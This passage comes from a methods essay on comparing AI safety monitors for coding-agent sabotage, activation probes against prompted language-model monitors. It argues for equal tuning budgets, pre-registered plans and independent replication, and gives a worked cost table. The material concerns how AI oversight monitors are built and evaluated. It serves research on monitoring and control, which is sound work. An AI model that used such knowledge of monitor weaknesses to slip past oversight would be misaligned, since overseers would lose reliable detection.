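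Suppose the prompted monitor's best score rises from 0.905 to 0.922 between trials 20 and 30, so it has not levelled off. The probe's best score rises by only 0.007, but its best regularisation strength is the highest value in the search range. Both get ten more trials, and the person tuning the probe tries stronger regularisation. By trial 40, both scores have levelled off and neither monitor's best settings are at the edge of its search range.

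The team then freezes the best configuration of each monitor and runs it once on the test set. It also tests each side's first configuration, a sensible default chosen before the search. It publishes this table with both search spaces and the full prompts:

| | Probe | Prompted monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Best validation AUROC after 10, 20, 30 and 40 trials | 0.915, 0.924, 0.931, 0.936 | 0.897, 0.905, 0.922, 0.926 |
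| Best value at an edge | At 30 trials, not at 40 | No |
| Labelled examples in training or prompt | 2,000 | 8 |
| Labelled examples for choosing settings | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Cost of tuning | $66 | $330 |
| Hours of work | 14 | 19 |
| Test AUROC, first configuration | 0.889 | 0.871 |
| Test AUROC, chosen configuration | 0.925 | 0.915 |

Most of the $66 spent on the probe goes to running the coding agent's model once over the training and validation transcripts to collect activations. The team doesn't spend the rest of the $500 on thousands of extra probes, because $500 is a cap that it doesn't have to reach.

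The tuned probe leads by 0.010. If the two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.008 to 0.028, so the test doesn't establish that either is better. A team that tuned only the probe would have reported a lead of 0.054, including the baseline's under-tuning gap of 0.044.

Under this protocol, the interval accounts for chance in the test data but not in the search, and another 40 trials might have found a better or worse prompt. AlgoPerf's organisers deal with this by repeating the search, which would take little compute for the probe but would multiply the compute needed for the prompted monitor. The prompted monitor also made little use of the 2,000 training examples. A fine-tuned language model, with its own 40 trials, would be a stronger baseline for an operator who has that many labels.

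### Objections to parity

Equal budgets put methods with many settings at a disadvantage. Kasimbeg and colleagues (2026) accept that this is unavoidable when the budget is limited. A hundred trials are equivalent to a grid with fewer than two values for each of AdEMAMix's seven settings, but between four and five for each of NAdamW's three. The search may therefore have missed good configurations for AdEMAMix.

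But anyone who uses a method with many settings also has to tune them, so the disadvantage is partly real. The method's inventors can reduce it by fixing the unimportant settings and recommending narrow ranges for the rest, as AlgoPerf allows. The number of settings can also be a poor guide to how much tuning a method needs. Wen and colleagues found that as models and datasets grew, Muon needed only its learning rate retuned, while AdamW needed four settings retuned. In monitoring, the baseline is often the method with the most choices, because a prompt can be written in so many ways. A limit of 30 trials may therefore favor the probe too much.

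The computing required for tuning is a stronger objection in some fields than in others. Scoring the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, and the TabArena experiments would have taken about 15 years if run one after another. Tuning both monitors in the worked example costs about $400, but fine-tuning large language models as monitors could cost far more, and few teams could afford 40 trials.

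A team can save money without favouring one side. AlgoPerf's organisers cut the number of trials, and later the time limit for self-tuning. Wen and colleagues tuned thoroughly on small models, then used the results to predict good settings for a larger model. When they checked one prediction with a full search, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found. A team can also give both sides a smaller tuning budget. With five trials each, two equally good monitors are equally likely to win, and at the example's prices, testing five prompts instead of one costs only $24 more. A team that can't afford that can claim only that its probe beat one particular prompt.

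A single score after 40 trials on each side hides how easy each was to tune, and some people may also object that ease of tuning is a merit. In the worked example, the probe leads by 0.018 with the first configurations and by 0.010 after 40 trials. The first lead could matter more to an operator with no time for tuning. Publishing the scores of the first configurations and the results at several budgets shows such operators what they would get. AlgoPerf has a self-tuning contest for the same reason.

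But a claim that a method is easy to tune needs its own test. Dahl and colleagues knew of no popular training algorithm for which anyone had precisely defined this property and convincingly demonstrated it. Good default settings may also come from a long search on the tasks in the paper. A monitoring team could check for this by freezing the defaults of both monitors and running the monitors on a kind of sabotage that was not used to develop either one.

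## Pre-registering the comparison

A team can commit to fair tuning rules before running any experiments. Pre-registration means writing down the hypotheses, experiments and planned analysis, then filing the document somewhere that records the date. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) traces the practice to clinical trials and adds that researchers should follow the plan as closely as possible and report any divergence. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found that pre-registration was increasingly common in medicine and psychology but rarely discussed in research on language technology.

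A registered report goes further. Reviewers judge the plan, and a journal or conference decides whether to publish the study, before anyone has results.

A dated plan only makes later changes visible, but review before results also reduces the incentive to under-tune the baseline. If a paper will be published whatever the results, its authors lose much less when a well-tuned prompt ties with their new probe. Reviewers can also object to a weak baseline while there is still time to improve it.

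### What the plan should fix

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering in two steps. Before training any model, researchers write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After tuning but before evaluating on the test set, they record the final model, how they trained it, whether they have already seen the test data, and any changes to the first plan.

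They warn that researchers may inflate the benefit of a new model by tuning it more than the baselines. But their form asks only which baselines a study will use, and the sample answer is "Logistic regression with the same features". A team could fill in the whole form honestly and still run its baseline once with default settings. A plan for comparing monitors needs more detail:

| Item in the plan | Example | Problem it addresses |
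|---|---|---|
| Baselines | A prompted monitor on a named model version; a linear probe | Dropping a baseline that turns out to be strong |
| Search spaces | Layers and pooling rules for the probe; prompt designs and answer scales for the prompted monitor | Searching widely on one side only |
| Budgets | 30 trials each, with one rule for extensions | Abandoning the baseline as soon as it falls behind |
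| Validation metric | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Tuning the baseline for one goal and judging it on another |
| Smallest gain that counts | 0.02 | Presenting a trivial lead as an advance |
| Opening of the test set | Once, after the team has frozen both monitors | Selection optimism |
| Departures | A dated list that gives reasons and any results already known | Extra tuning that readers can't see |

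A team can register the procedure that will produce its prompts, even though it can't list every prompt in advance. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) did this for GEPA, the automatic prompt optimiser that Storf and colleagues also tried. The plan specified two seeds and a rule for selecting the winner, and the researchers kept the test data sealed until they had frozen it. For prompts written by people, a plan could specify who writes them, how many they write and which mistakes they may read.

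Researchers need to settle on the metric early because it can change how good a result looks. Hofman and colleagues describe a study that predicted how often people would share a social media post. With the same data, a model could be nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would reach 10 shares, yet explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. The high accuracy is weak evidence of predictive skill because few posts reach 10 shares.

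The smallest gain that counts also helps determine how much test data the team needs. If the team in the earlier worked example had registered 0.02 as that minimum, its interval of −0.008 to 0.028 would neither establish a gain that large nor rule one out. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many test transcripts.

### A declared search of 24 runs

*First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026) shows the uses and limits of a declared search. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. Liu's version lets a later token cancel some earlier ones while leaving older ones in place. The paper compares it with existing kinds of attention, mostly in small one-layer models trained on artificial tasks.

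For three families of tasks, Liu declared the same search of 24 tuning runs for every method. Methods with an extra setting got three learning rates, four values of that setting and two seeds. Methods without one got 12 learning rates and two seeds. Liu then listed four departures:

- Several methods got more than 24 runs, because Liu extended some search ranges, fixed failures on control tasks and chose the new method's learning rate a second time.
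- Some configurations came from exploratory runs instead of the declared search.
- Two learning rates lay at the upper end of their ranges, and Liu did not extend those ranges.
- One variant took over the new method's learning rate without a search of its own.

These are the actual searches for two of the task families. A dash means that the search was not part of that comparison.

| Method | Runs, first family | GPU minutes | Runs, second family | GPU minutes |
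|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Passage Attention (new) | 48 | 46.3 | 36 | 32.5 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 40 | 28.9 | – | – |
| Selective Attention | 40 | 30.2 | 44 | 32.6 |
| Dynamic Context Pruning | – | – | 44 | 66.7 |
| Standard attention, three versions | 24 to 28 | 15.8 to 16.6 | – | – |

The new method got up to twice as many runs as its baselines in the first family, but fewer than they did in the second. The declaration did not prevent either imbalance, but it gave readers a number to compare with what happened.

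The extra runs probably had little effect on the main conclusion in the first family. Liu proved that, at the size tested, the Forgetting Transformer and standard attention could not solve the harder versions of the task with any tuning. Both failed with all 15 seeds, while the new method succeeded with 11 to 13. Selective Attention, which the proof doesn't cover, succeeded with 13 to 15.

A sceptical reader looking for an under-tuned baseline would do better to re-run the comparison in the third family. There, the new method succeeded with 13 of 15 seeds, while Selective Attention and a variant of the new method succeeded with none. The Selective Attention configuration came from exploratory runs that tried only two of the four declared values for its extra setting, and its learning rate was at the edge of the range. The variant had no search of its own. Liu's proof rules out a perfect solution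 by Selective Attention, but not one within the tolerance that counted as success. Both rivals solved an easier version with all 15 seeds, so their settings were at least adequate for that version.

Liu also trained four larger language models without any search, using a published recipe for the Forgetting Transformer. The new method had a slightly lower loss than the Forgetting Transformer. The recipe came from the Forgetting Transformer's creators, so the lack of tuning probably didn't favour the new method in that comparison, but it may have hurt the other two baselines. Liu trained each model with only one seed.

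### Whether pre-registration changes results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

A gap of 52 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But researchers were not randomly assigned to a format, and they may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, such as a famous finding they want to replicate. The format may therefore be responsible for only part of the gap.

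Boulesteix and colleagues found a similar excess of positive results in papers that propose new methods. Registered reports would probably lead to more published results in which the new method ties or loses, but they would not automatically improve the baselines. If reviewers accept a badly written prompt as the baseline, a probe will beat it just as reliably in a registered report.

Machine learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale. Workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 reviewed and accepted papers before the authors ran their experiments. The workshops showed that reviewers and authors could work this way, but nobody seems to have counted the positive results to compare with the psychology figures. Hofman and colleagues consider registered reports harder to organise than simple pre-registration because someone has to find qualified reviewers for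 every plan.

The researchers tried their own two-step form on six doctoral students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to a single approach before training, and would probably have tried more than one otherwise. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. Three of the six said that after a disappointing test score they would take steps that involved going back to the test data. The form seems to help, but some people need to learn why it matters. The researchers left out the question about baselines, so the study offers no evidence on whether registering a plan makes people tune baselines better.

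### Recent plans in AI research

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) is the recent study closest to a monitor comparison. The language model Gemma 4 31B read a puzzle with two branching paths and chose one. A probe then had to identify a step on the path the model had not chosen. One baseline used only seven features of the text and the model's choice.

Sion registered a search over 17 layers, two probe sizes and four regularisation strengths, with three seeds each, or 408 fits in total. The entire plan included only 20 logistic regressions, the kind of model the text baseline presumably used. On development data, the probe was right about both puzzles in a pair 3.0% of the time, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing, while the text baseline scored 15.6%. Sion left the method and the success criterion unchanged, opened the sealed test set once, and reported 2.0% for the probe and 19.5% for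 the baseline.

Here the winner had the smaller tuning search, so unequal tuning can't explain the result. But the plan also committed Sion to a poor probe. Later exploratory work showed that the probe's representation of the possible answers couldn't reliably identify even some labels printed in the puzzle. The registered result is therefore weak evidence against probes in general, though it is good evidence against that one.

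Other studies have reported unwelcome results after registering a plan. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of features inside a language model, found the reverse of its prediction. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, kept a permanent list of 18 completed studies, 17 of them negative. Both papers show that researchers can publish such results, but neither has a comparison group, so they cannot show that pre-registration was the reason they did.

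Published lists of departures can be just as informative. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, has a table that shows each registered test beside the test the researchers ran. They had registered a plan to send the questions alone, but they added a general instruction to be a helpful assistant. They also skipped a planned comparison of a judge's scores with physicians' scores, which would have led them to revise the judge's prompt if the two disagreed too much. Skipping a check like this could leave a prompted monitor under-tuned when it serves as a baseline. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) discloses that one experiment used the test set before the researchers froze their plan, and it lists every later use.

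None of these studies compares a probe with a tuned prompted monitor.

### Limits and replies

A team can pre-register a weak baseline. A plan to try "fifty probes and one prompt" is clear, but following it exactly would produce the unfair comparison in the invented example at the start. The best safeguard is to have someone outside the team review the baseline plan before the first trial, ideally someone who uses such baselines in their own work. This takes much less time than a full registered report, because the reviewer only has to say whether they would expect the planned search to find a good version of the baseline.

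Tuning can also happen before registration. Suppose a team has secretly tried 50 probes, then registers 30 trials for each monitor. In the normal model described earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.03 and no noise, the probe has an expected advantage of about 0.012 AUROC over an equally good prompted monitor. With 1,000 earlier trials, the advantage would be about 0.036. Registering a reasonable budget for the baseline therefore limits the advantage from earlier tuning, even if the team never discloses that tuning.

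Time-stamped search logs would also help. A student in the study by Hofman and colleagues suggested logging each action during data preparation and training. For monitors, software could record every configuration the team tries, including early prompt drafts, and its validation score as the team works. A team could still run trials outside the logged system, but it would have to hide them deliberately.

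A dated plan is weaker protection than it may seem. Lu had designed a program to block publication of any study without an earlier plan, then found that it was not connected and had no evidence that it ever had been. Lu concludes that a timestamp only records a date and doesn't enforce the rule. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, fixed the final form of its main analysis five minutes before first saving results to the project's record. The paper discloses this, but the dates alone can't show what anyone had already seen.

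A pre-registered plan also doesn't protect against mistakes in the code. One of Lu's registered checks passed with a correlation of 0.523, but the correlation fell to 0.047 once Lu excluded meaningless filler tokens from the data.

Many prompted monitors run on models that only the provider controls. Sion could specify an exact version of Gemma because its weights are public. A provider can withdraw a model between registration and testing, or change a safety filter without changing the model's name. The team can reduce this risk by tuning and testing within a few days, saving every output, and rescoring a fixed sample of transcripts at the end to detect changes. The plan should also name a replacement model and include a full prompt search for it, since the best prompt for one model may not suit another. A registered report makes this harder because months of review may leave the baseline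 on an outdated model.

Pre-registration doesn't forbid exploration, as *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) points out. Researchers only have to label it. Some researchers, including one of the six students, object that plans restrict creativity, and early work on a monitor does need freedom, because nobody knows in advance which layer or question will be useful. Labelling leaves room for that work. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probing study, for example, separates analyses with a frozen plan from exploratory ones, pilots, and later analyses whose interpretation the researchers fixed before seeing the result. An automated search can work this way too. The system in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which looks for unusual behaviour in language models, has to choose the statistical test for each hypothesis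 before it receives any responses.

Researchers usually combine free exploration with a firm test by adding a separate confirmation stage. *One Run Is Not Enough* found two patterns on one computing platform, froze them as code, and tested them on another. A monitoring team could explore freely, register its plan, and then collect new transcripts.

New data alone would not make the comparison fair, so the baseline still needs its own full search before the team freezes anything.

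### Comparisons by people with no stake

Even with all of these safeguards, the new monitor's inventors still tune the baseline. Someone else could run the comparison instead. The newer methods that Buchka and colleagues tracked won much less often when people other than their inventors tested them.

This kind of outside check seems to be uncommon in AI safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only person who judged the papers. Navaie proposes that researchers commission at least one "independent, hostile replication" for any major safety claim.

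A hostile replicator, while independent, might tune the baseline harder than the new monitor, so replicators should register their searches too. Johny and Sankoorikal, for example, specified only part of their seizure-detection re-run in advance. Neutral researchers, though, may know neither monitor well enough to get the best performance from it.

A contest avoids both problems by letting supporters of each method do the tuning. An organiser publishes training and validation data, keeps the test labels secret, and scores each entry once. Hofman and colleagues describe this as a way to stop researchers from fitting their models to the test set.

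It is hard to find someone motivated to tune a prompted monitor. A new probe has inventors who want it to do well, but usually nobody's reputation depends on a plain prompt. The contest organiser could offer a prize for the best prompt, or pay an experienced prompt writer for as many hours as the probe's inventors spend on the contest.
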